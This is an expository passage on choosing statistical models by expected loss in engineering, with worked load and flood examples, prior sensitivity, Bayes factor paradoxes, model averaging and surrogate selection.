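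For that version, the flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year was 7.05 in the study's units. A Gumbel fitted by one of the three methods they tried had a lower mean squared error (3.88) than the Wakeby (5.90), even though the Wakeby was the right family. The normal had been similarly competitive in 1975. But the Gumbel estimate was too low in 91% of the records, with an average error of −1.58 over all records. The Wakeby estimate was too low in 61%, with an average error of −0.14. Landwehr and colleagues warn that relying on mean squared error alone could lead to dangerous underdesign, and is justified only for someone indifferent between building too much and too little.

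Their figures also give a rough switching point. For the flood with a 5% chance of exceedance, the Gumbel has an expected overestimate of 0.21 and an expected underestimate of 0.45, compared with 0.29 and 0.40 for the Wakeby. If losses are proportional to the error, the Gumbel is better until a unit of underdesign causes about 1.6 times as much loss as a unit of overdesign, and the Wakeby is better beyond that. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because the figures are rounded.

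### A loss that measures fit

Two of the laboratory studies that applied the method define the loss by how well a model performs a technical task, without putting a price on the consequences. For the rig with a small mass inside a heavy frame, Kamariotis and Chatzi calculated the root-mean-square difference between the computed and measured vibration from 0 to 100 Hz, relative to the size of the measured signal. The average utilities that favoured the one-mass model are functions of this difference, which is a squared-error loss on the response amplitude that weights errors equally at all frequencies.

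Both models had already been fitted to the record used to score them, so each model's score measures goodness of fit, even though the procedure is set up as a decision. A stricter test would score the models on a record that was not used to fit them. Such a test seems possible, because the engineering challenge that supplied the rig includes measurements from different versions of it.

A second difficulty is that the choice of model depends on what the user will know when using it. The one-mass model needs the measured motion of the frame, so its higher score matters only to somebody who will always have a sensor there. An engineer who knows only the force of the next hammer blow needs the two-mass model, which takes that force as its input. For the resonant frequencies, the second use that Kamariotis and Chatzi consider, a suitable loss might be 0 for a model that can represent both resonances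 and 1 for one that cannot, however closely it fits.

Kamariotis and Chatzi also intend the utility to include the cost of computing. If accuracy and cost had favored different models, they would have needed to decide how much accuracy an hour of computing is worth, which a score between 0 and 1 does not determine.

### Explaining the strain and predicting failure

Silionis and Anyfantis scored models of a corroding steel specimen both on the readings of a single strain gauge and on the probability of failure. The two sets of results differed, which shows why fit to the data is a poor substitute for the intended use. During the first 200 minutes, before the corrosion had any visible effect, they used the readings to estimate the stiffness of the steel. Every model fit the data almost perfectly, with a utility of about 0.97 on one measure of fit and 0.99 on another. Since the models fit about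 equally well, the best choice was the one that needed the least computation, a textbook beam formula.

They then used the readings from the end of the test to estimate how much steel had corroded away. All the models again explained the strain almost perfectly and equally well, but with different estimates of lost thickness. The beam formula, which assumes even thinning, explained the extra strain with a smaller loss. A little thinning everywhere and deeper thinning in one patch can produce the same reading on a single gauge. But the steel begins to fail where the stress is highest, and that location depends on where the thinning is.

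All the candidates had considerably lower utility for estimating the probability of failure. The detailed computer models did only modestly better than the beam formula, and Silionis and Anyfantis note that strict limits on cost could favour the formula. Knowing the true shape of the corroded area did not always help. Two candidates treated the steel as a thin shell, one with uniform thinning and the other with zones based on the scan made after the test. Their utilities were virtually the same, because a shell model misses the local stress concentrations caused by the uneven corrosion.

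The third task was to forecast the corrosion. Silionis and Anyfantis fitted two growth laws to the readings from minute 200 to minute 800 and compared the forecasts with the rest of the test. One law levels off at a maximum, as natural corrosion often does. When fitted, it levelled off too early and forecast badly. The law with no maximum followed the trend. The choice of growth law therefore mattered more than the choice among the structural models, whose relative utilities stayed the same as in the second task.

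Silionis and Anyfantis gave equal weight to the two utilities. In the second task, the utility for explaining the strain was the same for every candidate, so the weights could change the size of the differences between the totals but not the order of the models. The size still matters when deciding whether a better model is worth its computing time. One run of a detailed solid model took about 10 seconds and one run of a shell model about one second, and such an assessment needs a great many runs. To judge whether a modest gain in utility justifies that time, the analyst would need to know the consequences of a wrong probability of failure, such as an unnecessary repair or a missed one.

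### When losses are unknown or disputed

The main practical objection to choosing by expected loss is that engineers rarely know the losses. Lives, lost business and damage to a river have no agreed price. An analyst who publishes a flood distribution can't foresee all its uses, and two users may want different things from it. The method is also open to abuse, because an analyst who sets the loss after seeing the results can often find one that favours their preferred model.

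A designer who ignores the loss and picks a model by fit still implicitly assumes a cost of overload when choosing a capacity. If the designer requires a one-in-a-thousand chance of overload, the normal model gives a capacity of 161.8, which would have the lowest expected cost if an overload cost about 5,900. The Gumbel model gives 198.7, which would have the lowest expected cost if an overload cost about 15,600. The same safety target therefore implies very different overload costs, and the designer accepts one of them by choosing a model.

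The method also needs less information than a complete list of costs. With two models, only the ratio of the two regrets matters. Karhunen (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Model Choice*, starts from four payoffs to a researcher who is looking for a real effect among noise: for finding a real effect (u₁), for missing it (u₂), for reporting a false one (u₃) and for rightly reporting nothing (u₄). If π is the probability that a real effect exists, p the chance that a method detects it and q the chance that the method includes a false one, the expected utility can be rearranged as

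π(u₁ − u₂)p − (1 − π)(u₄ − u₃)q + a constant.

The ranking of methods depends only on the ratio of the two factors that multiply p and q. A researcher doesn't have to assign a separate loss to each of the four outcomes, but setting the ratio does require judging how likely a real effect is.

An engineer who can give only a range for the loss can compare it with the switching point. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, anyone who thinks an overload costs between 6,000 and 100,000 should use the Gumbel. However, the best capacity under the Gumbel rises from about 184 to 228 over that range, so the engineer still needs a better estimate of the cost to set the design. An error in the loss can also be more expensive than an error in the model. An engineer who believes that an overload costs 2,000 when it really costs 10,000 uses the normal, builds to 154.3 and faces an expected cost of 242.6, which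 is 44.6 more than necessary with these two models. Believing that it costs 10,000 when it really costs 2,000 adds 21.0. Choosing the wrong model with the correct overload cost of 10,000 adds only 4.9.

A single decision maker who is unsure of the loss can treat it as another unknown state. *Flood-Damage-Reduction Project Evaluation with Explicit Consideration of Damage Cost Uncertainty* compares flood projects by their expected opportunity loss while treating the cost of the damage as uncertain. In the load example, the expected cost is proportional to the price of an overload. If that price is equally likely to be 2,000 or 10,000, whatever the load, the engineer can use the average of 6,000, which is slightly above 5,200, so the Gumbel is the better model.

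Averaging is harder to defend when the losses fall on different people. Suppose an overload would cost the owner of the structure 2,000 and the neighbours another 8,000. The analyst would choose the normal model and a capacity of 154.3 if only the owner's losses counted, but the Gumbel and 191.8 if the neighbours' losses counted too. The analyst can report both results and the overload price at which the choice changes, but whether the neighbours' losses should count is a question for the law or for negotiation. Reporting that price also makes it harder to hide a loss figure picked to favour one model, because readers can see how much the price would have to change to reverse the choice.

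Karhunen uses simulated data to compare nine methods for choosing the variables in a regression under four settings of the payoffs, and reports results for different users. Researchers who want to avoid false positives do best by using BIC or its small-sample version BICc, which penalize extra variables heavily, or by reporting nothing at all. AIC, which penalizes them less, does not appear to be the best method for any of the payoffs. A researcher who would rather report a false effect than miss a real one might do better with a more permissive method, so ranking the nine methods by accuracy alone would mislead one group or the other.

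The calculations for the load example assume that the decision maker is neutral towards risk, and so regards a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of 100. Kamariotis and Chatzi make the same assumption about utility, as do Silionis and Anyfantis. A firm that an overload could bankrupt would be averse to risk. Suppose it rates a total cost of x as e^(x/1000), so that each further unit counts for more than the last. A small chance of an overload costing 2,000 is then about as bad for it as the same chance of one costing 1,000 × (e² − 1) = 6,390 is for a neutral firm. That is above 5,200, so the firm should use the Gumbel where a neutral one would use the normal. *Effects of Statistical Sampling Errors on Flood‐Damage‐Reduction Project Evaluation* applies a rule that allows for risk aversion to five flood-protection designs, where floods follow a Gumbel distribution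 whose parameters are uncertain.

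## Prior information when measurements are few

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the load example came from a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and the assumption that the normal and the Gumbel were equally probable beforehand. With evidence this weak, the probabilities depend mostly on that assumption. Prior information enters the calculation in three places: the list of candidate models, the prior probability of each model, and the range of values that each model's parameters might take. An engineer may know a lot about one and almost nothing about another, so each needs its own justification.

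### Which models belong on the list

Physical limits are the simplest reason for leaving a model out. Suppose that the load is the weight of water in a rooftop tank that overflows at 170 units. The normal and the Gumbel both give some probability to heavier loads, which cannot occur. If the engineer cuts both distributions off at 170, the best capacity under the Gumbel falls from 191.8 to 170. Knowing this limit therefore reduces the regret from using the normal when the Gumbel is true from 43.8 to about 18.

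Many loads have no such obvious limit, but if the quantity is a maximum, mathematics narrows the choice. The distribution of the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, can converge only to a member of the generalized extreme value family. A shape parameter of zero gives the Gumbel, a positive one the heavier-tailed Fréchet, and a negative one a distribution with an upper limit. Van Nooijen and Kolechkina (2017), in *A priori restrictions on the parameters of the generalized extreme value distribution*, argue that a distribution for a river's annual floods should come either from the physics of floods or from this family. The Dutch government needs to know about floods with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, but river records usually cover only 30 to 100 years. They therefore give no weight to the good fits that large studies report for other distributions, since a good fit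 to a short record is not evidence about floods much rarer than the record can contain.

A quantity with a finite maximum cannot lead to a Fréchet distribution, which seems to rule out the heaviest tails for any real river. Van Nooijen and Kolechkina report this argument alongside the hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis's work favouring the Fréchet for extreme rainfall and river flow, and they keep all three types of extreme-value distribution as candidates. A physical limit far above every load the designer cares about would do little to help choose among them.

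### How probable each model is

Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, illustrate the value of physical knowledge with a die that may not be fair. A physicist learns how the density varies inside the die but sees no throws. A statistician sees ten throws and, knowing nothing else, starts from equal probabilities for the six faces. Each then gives probabilities for the next throw. Ditlevsen and Madsen point out that the physicist's probabilities could well be better, because ten throws are a small sample. A statistician who learned of them would probably consider using them as the prior distribution instead of equal probabilities.

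Like the statistician, an engineer with only ten measurements of a load can look for prior information. A load that is the sum of many small independent contributions, such as the total weight stored in a warehouse, tends towards a normal distribution. This could justify prior odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the normal. Similarly, knowing that a load is a maximum could justify those odds in favour of the Gumbel. The exact figure is still a judgement.

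Equal prior probabilities are also a judgement, and they depend on the engineer's list of candidate models. If the only candidates are the normal and Gumbel distributions, equal priors give a heavy tail a probability of one half. Adding a second heavy-tailed distribution almost identical to the Gumbel raises this to two thirds, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the load.

### What the parameters might be

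For the mean of a normal distribution, Ditlevsen and Madsen show that a prior can be worth a definite number of measurements. If single values have standard deviation σ, and the engineer's belief about the mean has standard deviation σ₀, the prior has the same effect as a sample of size

r = (σ/σ₀)²

whose average is the engineer's best guess. For example, take σ = 20 and an engineer who puts the mean load at 100, give or take 10. The prior is worth r = 4 observations. If six recorded maxima then average 110, the revised estimate is (4 × 100 + 6 × 110)/10 = 106.

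Van Nooijen and Kolechkina use practical considerations to limit the parameters of river flood distributions. Because flows cannot be negative, the level that three floods in four exceed must be at least zero. They also assume that floods vary noticeably from year to year. For a Gumbel distribution, these conditions keep the location between about 0.32 and 15.7 times the scale. The Gumbel in the load example has a ratio of 5.8, well within this range.

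They also require the location to lie between the smallest and largest floods on record, because they assume that the record extends into both the lowest and the highest quarter of the true distribution. With 50 years of data, the chance that this assumption fails is about one in a million. Their formula gives 11% for ten years and 44% for five, so the limit is least trustworthy for the shortest records, where an engineer would most want help. The limit is also derived from the measurements, so it is not strictly prior information.

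### Choosing before there are any data

Without measurements, models cannot be ranked by fit, but prior probabilities are enough to calculate an expected loss. With equal priors, the expected loss in the load example is 0.5 × 170.8 + 0.5 × 251.1 = 211.0 for the normal and 199.6 for the Gumbel. The engineer should therefore start with the Gumbel and switch only if later data favor the normal by more than 2.08 to 1.

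*Model Selection in Applied Science and Engineering* stresses that a model's use matters most for high-risk systems, where an inappropriate model can lead to disaster. Contrary to the paper's criticism, the usual Bayesian selection does not always require data. An engineer who thinks the Gumbel is three times as probable as the normal can pick the Gumbel without any. But without data, Bayesian selection cannot choose between models with equal priors, which many analysts use by default.

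The paper led to an exchange in the same journal. Yuan's two-page *Discussion of “Model Selection in Applied Science and Engineering”* (2009) cited standard works on large-sample theory, empirical model-building and the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data. Field and Grigoriu's one-page *Closure to “Model Selection in Applied Science and Engineering”* (2009) cited only Yuan's discussion and Field's doctoral thesis.

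In 1979, Grigoriu and colleagues reported three consequences of choosing distributions by decision theory. An optimal distribution exists even under extreme uncertainty, such as when there are no data. The optimal distribution also varies less from sample to sample than one chosen by inference. When statistical information is limited, optimal distributions tend to favor conservative design, but they do so less as information accumulates.

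The load example shows why the choice varies less. Suppose the engineer starts from equal priors and records one lifetime maximum. A rule that picks the better-fitting model selects the Gumbel if the recorded load is 100, the normal if it is 102, and the Gumbel again if it is 141. Over many such records, it selects the normal 54% of the time if the normal is true and 40% of the time if the Gumbel is true, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The rule based on expected loss switches to the normal only if the recorded load is below about 66, which happens in about 5% of lifetimes if the normal is true and in under 1% if the Gumbel is true.

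The choice is conservative because the Gumbel, which leads to the stronger structure, is chosen even when its probability is as low as 0.32. Equal priors start it at 0.5, and a few measurements seldom move it far. If the normal is true, the log-likelihood ratio in its favor grows by 0.187 per record on average, so it takes about four records to reach log 2.08, where the choice switches to the normal. An engineer who initially thought the Gumbel three times as probable as the normal would need about ten.

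The margin shrinks smoothly if the engineer can choose any capacity instead of only the two that the models recommend.

| Probability of the Gumbel | Best capacity | Excess over the normal's 165.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181.3 | 16.2 |
| 0.4 | 178.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 168.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 165.4 | 0.3 |

The same table shows that a design capacity of 181.3 is conservative only compared with the normal. If the Gumbel is true, the best capacity is 191.8, so an engineer who starts at 181.3 has built too weak a structure, and further data would call for a stronger one.

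The tendency also depends on the costs and the priors. With an overload cost of 1,000, the Gumbel is the better choice only if its probability is above 0.57, so at equal priors the engineer uses the normal and builds the weaker structure. The same happens at a cost of 10,000 if the engineer has good reason to think the normal three times as probable as the Gumbel, since the Gumbel's prior probability is then 0.25. For an aircraft part, where extra weight burns more fuel on every flight, building too strong might be the more expensive mistake, and the optimal choice would then tend to be the lighter part.

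### How vague beliefs distort the probabilities

An engineer who knows little about a parameter may give it a very wide prior. This is usually harmless for estimating the parameter, but it can greatly change the probabilities of the models.

Suppose that a code of practice gives the mean load as exactly 100, and that an engineer suspects it has changed. One model keeps the mean at 100. The other allows any value, with a normal prior centred on 100. The lifetime maxima of 25 similar structures average 107.84. If single loads have a standard deviation of 20, an average of 25 has a standard deviation of 4, so the result is z = 1.96 standard deviations from 100, just on the border of significance at the conventional 5% level. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives the Bayes factor in favour of the restricted model, the one with the fixed mean:

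Bayes factor = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k))),

where k is the prior variance of the mean divided by the variance of the sample average.

An engineer who thinks that the mean could easily have moved by 40 units might use a prior standard deviation of 40, so that k = (40/4)² = 100. The square root is 10.05 and the exponential is 0.149, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.5. Someone who wants to assume as little as possible might use 400, so that k = 10,000. The exponential is almost unchanged at 0.147, but the square root is 100, and the Bayes factor rises to about 14.7. At equal prior probabilities, the same 25 measurements give a probability of 0.60 that the mean is still 100 under the first prior and 0.94 under the second.

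Meanwhile the estimate of the mean under the other model changes only from 107.76 to 107.84. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) describes the same contrast for repeated measurements of a bead that may have moved. As the prior widens, it stops affecting the estimated displacement but still determines whether the analyst concludes that the bead moved.

This happens because a Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the parameters. A prior with a standard deviation of 400 puts most of its probability on means such as −200 or 500, which would make an average of 107.84 practically impossible, and these values lower the average likelihood. The effect grows without limit as the prior widens. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that an infinitely wide prior makes the Bayes factor favour the restricted model whatever the data, which is known as Bartlett's paradox. In the related Lindley's paradox, which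 Dennis Lindley published in 1957, a significance test rejects the restricted model while the Bayes factor supports it.

People who choose a wide prior out of modesty rarely intend the strict standard of proof it sets. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) traces the problem to the level of the test, the chance of rejecting the restricted model when it is true, which falls as the prior variance grows. Rejecting whenever the Bayes factor is below 1 gives a level of about 3% at k = 100 and 0.24% at k = 10,000.

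Lovric shows that for z = 1.96 the Bayes factor equals 1 at k = 41.58, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 25.8 in the load example. The data favour a changed mean if the prior is narrower than this and the old mean if it is wider. Even the most favourable width, a standard deviation of 6.7, gives a Bayes factor of only 2.1 to 1 in favour of a changed mean.

Lovric concludes that Bayes factors for such exact hypotheses may be unsuitable as default measures of evidence. Some of the reversals are minor. In one example with 50 observations and z = 2, the Bayes factor goes from 0.83 to 1.47 as the prior standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.5 times that of a single observation, but both values indicate almost no evidence either way. The reversal is more serious in an example with 5,000 observations, where the Bayes factor ranges from 0.62 to 20.7 across priors that Lovric considers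 defensible. A decision can also switch at a Bayes factor other than 1. If the restricted model had to be 2.08 times as probable to be worth using, as the normal does in the load example, the priors of 40 and 400 would lead to opposite choices.

This problem affects comparisons of the normal with the Gumbel less, because both have a mean and a standard deviation, and a vague prior on a shared parameter largely cancels. *The Importance of Prior Choice in Model Selection* (2011), on models of biological populations, warns that vague priors favour the simplest model, except when they are on shared parameters. Flood studies often compare models with different numbers of parameters. In *Bayesian estimation of design loads*, Van Noortwijk, Kalk and Chbab used Bayes factors to weight nine distributions for the 1,250-year floods of the Rhine and the Meuse, from the one-parameter exponential to a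 three-parameter generalized gamma. They chose Jeffreys priors, a standard kind of vague prior, so that the observations would determine the result. Such priors often have no finite total. Multiplying one by ten leaves the estimated parameters unchanged but makes the model's average likelihood ten times as large, so the weights then depend on a convention for fixing the multiplier.

### Remedies for vague priors

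The most direct remedy is to make the prior no wider than our uncertainty requires. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) recommends a prior that just covers the interval where the parameter must lie, followed by a sample large enough to keep the bias towards either conclusion small. *The Importance of Prior Choice in Model Selection* gets a usable prior by excluding pathological cases that nobody would expect in the populations under study. The limits that van Nooijen and Kolechkina set for floods can serve the same purpose. In the load example, a prior standard deviation of 400 is clearly too wide, because it gives a negative mean load a probability of about 0.4.

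More data also help. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) simulates data from a model whose parameter is 2 and gives that parameter a uniform prior from zero to a limit L. With L at a million, the Bayes factor picked the wrong model every time. For a given L, the number of errors fell quickly as the sample grew. But an engineer with six measurements cannot use this remedy and is better off choosing L more carefully.

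Two other proposals change the restricted model or its prior probability. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) replaces the exact value with a range of acceptable ones, for instance a mean between 98 and 102 instead of exactly 100. This suits engineers, who rarely care about a difference of half a unit, but the width of the prior outside that range still matters. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) sets the prior probability of the restricted model together with the spread of the parameter's prior. Making the prior odds on the unchanged mean about ten times lower would offset an increase in that prior's standard deviation from 40 to 400.

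### Are the priors arbitrary?

Two engineers with the same measurements but different priors can choose different models, so critics can say that the method replaces an arbitrary distribution with an arbitrary prior. The best response is to calculate how much the prior would have to change to alter the choice. For the load example, the table shows the minimum prior probability at which the Gumbel model is the better choice.

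| Likelihood ratio in favour of the normal | Overload costs 2,000 | Overload costs 10,000 | Overload costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

If an overload costs 100,000 and the likelihood ratio is 1.5, only someone who had given the Gumbel less than an 18% chance would use the normal, so most disagreements about the prior don't affect the choice. If it costs 10,000, engineers with priors of 0.3 and 0.75 for the Gumbel will choose differently, and the data don't settle which model to use. The first engineer would expect to lose 6.6 units by using the Gumbel instead of the normal, while the second would expect to lose 22.2 by using the normal instead of the Gumbel. A cautious client might therefore reasonably take the Gumbel.

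JCSS asks that any method for calculating reliability be able to produce a sensitivity analysis, including the importance of each uncertain parameter. That analysis should also cover the probabilities of the models and the widths of the parameter priors, particularly if the candidate models differ in size.

Engineers can also compare their probabilities with what happens over a longer period. Ditlevsen and Madsen propose recording, each time a method of judgement gives an event a stated probability, whether the event occurred. If the method is sound, the standard deviation of the observed frequency after n independent cases is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.05 after 100 cases. A method whose 50% events happen 70% of the time over 100 cases therefore needs revising. The comparison works for moderate probabilities, such as the chance that a load exceeds its predicted median. Observing a hundred structures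 gives almost no information about an overload with a probability of one in a thousand, so the prior for the tail still has to rest on physical reasoning.

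## Whether to choose one model at all

An engineer who gives the normal a probability of 0.6 and the Gumbel 0.4 does not have to design as if either were certain. Model averaging keeps both candidates and predicts with a mixture, in which each model's distribution counts in proportion to its probability:

p(y) = Σ p(j) p_j(y), summed over the models j.

Here p_j(y) is the density that model j assigns to a load of y. As Draper notes, choosing one "best" model and ignoring the others is the special case in which that model gets all the weight.

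Draper objects that the special case makes people too confident. He cites simulations by Adams, who in 1991 fitted regressions to data whose outcome was unrelated to the predictors. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as good, so in such data it should average 0.5. Adams tried 114 strategies for building the regression. Every strategy that used the data to select variables by either of two common procedures gave an average p-value below 0.01, low enough to suggest a real relationship.

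### The best design for the mixture

In the load example, the best capacity under the mixture is 178.3, which is again where the density has fallen to 1/10,000. The Gumbel supplies about 94% of the density there, despite its smaller weight, because the normal has almost no probability that far out. The chance of overload under the mixture is 0.00151, so the expected cost is 178.3 + 15.1 = 193.4. Using only the Gumbel, the better single model, gives an expected cost of 198.0, and using only the normal, the more probable one, gives 202.9.

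The mixture design is never the best one in hindsight, but its regret is about 8 whichever model is true, compared with 21.0 or 43.8 for committing to the wrong model. If the normal is true, the mixture design costs 178.8 and the best design costs 170.8. If the Gumbel is true, the costs are 215.3 and 207.4. *Model Averaging Under Flexible Loss Functions* (2025) describes averaging as a type of insurance against a single model that fits badly, which is a fair description of these figures.

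Averaging the distributions is different from averaging the designs. The weighted average of the two capacities, 0.6 × 165.1 + 0.4 × 191.8, is 175.8, and its expected cost is 193.6. In this case that is nearly as good as choosing the capacity from the averaged distribution, but if one model calls for a bridge and the other for a tunnel, there is no average design. Each option still has an expected cost under the mixture, so the two can be compared.

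The gain from averaging depends on how much doubt there is.

| Probability of the Gumbel | Better single model | Its expected cost | Best capacity | Expected cost at that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Normal | 178.8 | 168.1 | 178.2 |
| 0.32 | Normal | 196.5 | 175.7 | 190.2 |
| 0.4 | Gumbel | 198.0 | 178.3 | 193.4 |
| 0.5 | Gumbel | 199.6 | 181.3 | 196.7 |
| 0.9 | Gumbel | 205.8 | 190.1 | 205.7 |

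The saving is greatest near the switching point of 0.32, where the engineer has the least reason to prefer one model to the other. It is a little over 6 units there and almost zero at 0.9.

An engineer who could learn the true model before building would have an expected loss of 170.8 with probability 0.6 and 207.4 with probability 0.4, an average of 185.4. The mixture design has an expected loss of 193.4, so that knowledge is worth 8.0. A test used only to tell the normal from the Gumbel can't be worth more than this, and a test that leaves some doubt is worth less. If the engineer had to build one of the two models' own designs, the expected loss would be 198.0 and the same knowledge would be worth 12.6, so averaging also reduces the amount worth spending on further tests.

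### Why committing to one model cannot lower the expected loss

The best model can never have a lower expected loss than the best design, because each model's own design d_i is one of the acts open to the engineer. If A is the set of all those acts, R(a) is the expected loss of act a, and a* is the act with the smallest R, then

R(a*) ≤ R(d_i) for every model i.

The two sides are equal only if one of the d_i is a best act, for example when one candidate is certain or all candidates lead to the same design.

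The inequality concerns the engineer's own probabilities, which can be badly wrong. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth, and treated one scenario as the plausible middle case. Draper calculates that an equally weighted average of the ten models under that scenario gives a 1986 price of about $39, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. One of the other eleven scenarios resembled what happened, but averaging only over the models gave it no weight.

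The weights in an average must also be estimated, and with little data, poor estimates could cancel the gain from averaging. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) reviews the evidence in the regression setting. In simulations by Yang (2003), averaging helped more when the choice of model was more uncertain, which matches the pattern in the table. Le and Clarke (2022) gave conditions under which several averaging methods do at least as well in large samples as every model they combine, if the loss is squared prediction error.

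*Non-nested least-squares model averaging* (2026) compares the best average with the best single model. Under some conditions, their expected losses shrink at the same rate as the data grow, but the average's loss remains lower by a proportion that doesn't vanish. A model that predicts badly by itself can still improve the average if it captures something that the others miss. For instance, if the true value is 100 and two models predict 97 and 109, an average that gives the first model three quarters of the weight predicts 100.

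### What a single model saves

The proof assumed that any act is allowed and that averaging takes no extra work, but neither assumption always holds. To average two models, an engineer has to fit and run both. For the corroding steel specimen, each run took about 10 seconds with the solid model and one second with the shell model, so 100,000 runs would take about 12 days with the solid model and 28 hours with the shell model. Averaging would therefore add about 12 days of computing for an engineer who could have used the shell model alone.

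A single model is also easier to explain. A Gumbel distribution can be interpreted physically as the largest of many loads, while a 60:40 mixture mainly reflects the engineer's doubt. A code of practice may also require one standard type of distribution, as the JCSS code does. The mixture is then either excluded from A or carries the cost of a special approval.

The loss should include these costs. If they add k to the loss from averaging, the engineer should average only when it otherwise reduces the expected loss by more than k. At a Gumbel probability of 0.4, the saving is about 4.6 units, so a k of 5 would justify using the Gumbel alone. At 0.9, an hour of extra work might outweigh the saving. Selection is then a reasonable way to save effort, and the engineer doesn't have to believe the selected model is true.

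### The paradox of the free variable

The theory is clearest when the reason to prefer a simpler model is that it needs fewer measurements. In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, Kadane and Dickey (1980) considered someone who must predict a quantity y from a list of variables. The person chooses a prediction formula, and the utility is the negative of the squared error, plus a reward if the formula uses fewer variables. In the simplest case, the reward goes to a formula that always makes the same prediction, because it requires no measurements.

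Suppose that the largest load has a variance of 400, as in the example, and that a wind survey of the site would explain 9% of that variance. Predicting the mean load at every site gives an expected squared error of 400, and predicting from the survey gives 364. The survey is therefore worth doing only if it costs less than the equivalent of 36 units of squared error.

If the wind survey is free, using it can never raise the lowest achievable expected loss, because the formulas that may use the survey include all those that ignore it. A decision maker should therefore use every free variable.

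This contradicts the usual advice against using many variables in a regression with few observations. When an analyst fits r coefficients to n observations by least squares, the expected squared error of a new prediction is about (1 + r/n)σ², where σ² is the variance that the variables leave unexplained. With 20 observations and σ² = 400, each useless variable adds 20 to the error, so ten of them raise it from 400 to 600. Kadane and Dickey credit Dennis Lindley with naming this conflict the paradox of Bayesian overfitting.

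Their own formula shows where the two calculations part. If the analyst starts with no knowledge of the coefficients, the expected squared error of the best formula using a given set of variables is

(1 + r/n) s² v/(v − 2) + S/n.

Here s² is the estimate of the unexplained variance, v is n − r, and S is the amount by which leaving out the other variables raises the sum of squared errors in the data. r counts every variable in the full model, including those left out of the prediction, because an analyst who admits that ten variables might matter is still unsure of ten coefficients after dropping some of them. Kadane and Dickey call the first term the "cost of doing business". Dropping variables leaves it unchanged and can only increase the second term.

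They offer two explanations of the paradox. The first is that assuming no prior knowledge of the coefficients describes anyone's beliefs poorly. The assumption is a good approximation when there are many more observations than variables, but it fails when there are not, which is when overfitting happens. Suppose an engineer expects a coefficient to be zero, give or take 0.5, and the data give an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. The revised estimate is 0.18. The variable stays in the formula but has almost no effect, so it causes little of the damage that the ordinary advice warns about.

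The second explanation is that analysts left the benefits of simplicity out of the utility. If the utility includes a reward for each variable dropped, the best choice is to drop a variable when S is less than n times the reward. For example, suppose a variable explains 6 units of variance and costs 10 units to measure. In 1,000 records, S is about 6,000. If the unexplained variance is 400, the variable is significant at the 5% level when S exceeds about 1,540, but it is worth using only when S exceeds 10,000. The best choice is therefore to leave it out, even though it is significant.

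The one exception to the need for a reward is when the prior gives a positive probability to a coefficient of exactly zero and the utility treats all large errors as about equally bad. The simpler formula can then be best even when the extra variable is free. Kadane and Dickey think such priors are usually unrealistic in the social sciences. An engineer with a physical reason to rule out an effect may be more justified in using one.

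### Charging for variables and charging for complexity

Lindley had already proposed in 1968 weighing the cost of observing each variable against the expected benefit of having it, as Faden and Rausser (1976) explain in *Econometric Policy Model Construction*. This reason for leaving variables out fits the survey example well, but it does not affect the choice among models that need no further measurements.

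Polynomials are the awkward case because an engineer who has measured x can compute x², x³ and all the higher powers without further measurement. Lindley conceded that his method would then fit a polynomial of degree n − 1 to n points, and so pass through every point. He thought this absurd and said that in practice he would fit a low-degree polynomial, "but I do not know why". Kadane and Dickey's scheme has the same problem, because once it admits a variable it also admits every function of that variable.

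Faden and Rausser's answer was to penalize complexity, counting the money, time and effort needed to develop a model, store its data, solve it and explain its results. In a regression, the work of tabulating the data grows in proportion to the number of variables, that of printing the covariance table with its square, and that of inverting a matrix with its cube. They therefore suggested a cubic formula as one possible penalty. They judged accuracy against the analyst's full set of beliefs, but accepted a deliberate departure from those beliefs if it saved enough money, time and effort.

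Part of Lindley's difficulty disappears without a penalty for complexity. If the engineer expects the coefficients of the high powers to be small, the high-degree polynomial will be nearly the same curve as a low-degree one, just as the coefficient of 3 shrank to 0.18. The penalty is then needed only to explain why anyone would write down the shorter formula, and saving effort is a believable reason to do so.

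### Cheap substitutes for expensive simulations

Computing time matters most obviously when a simulation takes hours and an engineer replaces it with a quick surrogate. Field's *A decision-theoretic method for surrogate model selection* presents a way to choose among surrogates by their intended use, and applies it to finding the minimum of a function and designing a physical system under uncertainty. The 2008 journal version covers finding the minimum and designing a simple oscillator, and adds an example that quantifies the uncertainty in a complex system's response to severe shock and vibration.

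An example shows why a model's use matters. Suppose a simulation could give the cost of five designs, and an engineer has two surrogates for the simulation.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost by simulation | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Cost by surrogate A | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Cost by surrogate B | 12 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Surrogate A fits much better than B, with a root-mean-square error of 0.5 against 2. But A puts the minimum at design 4, which really costs 5, while B correctly picks design 3, which costs 4. A is therefore better for predicting what a given design will cost, but B is better for finding the cheapest design, since it has no regret and A has a regret of 1. Neither root-mean-square error nor regret would be enough to judge a surrogate used to estimate the uncertainty in a system's response to shock, because the engineer needs it to be accurate over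 the whole range of conditions that might occur.

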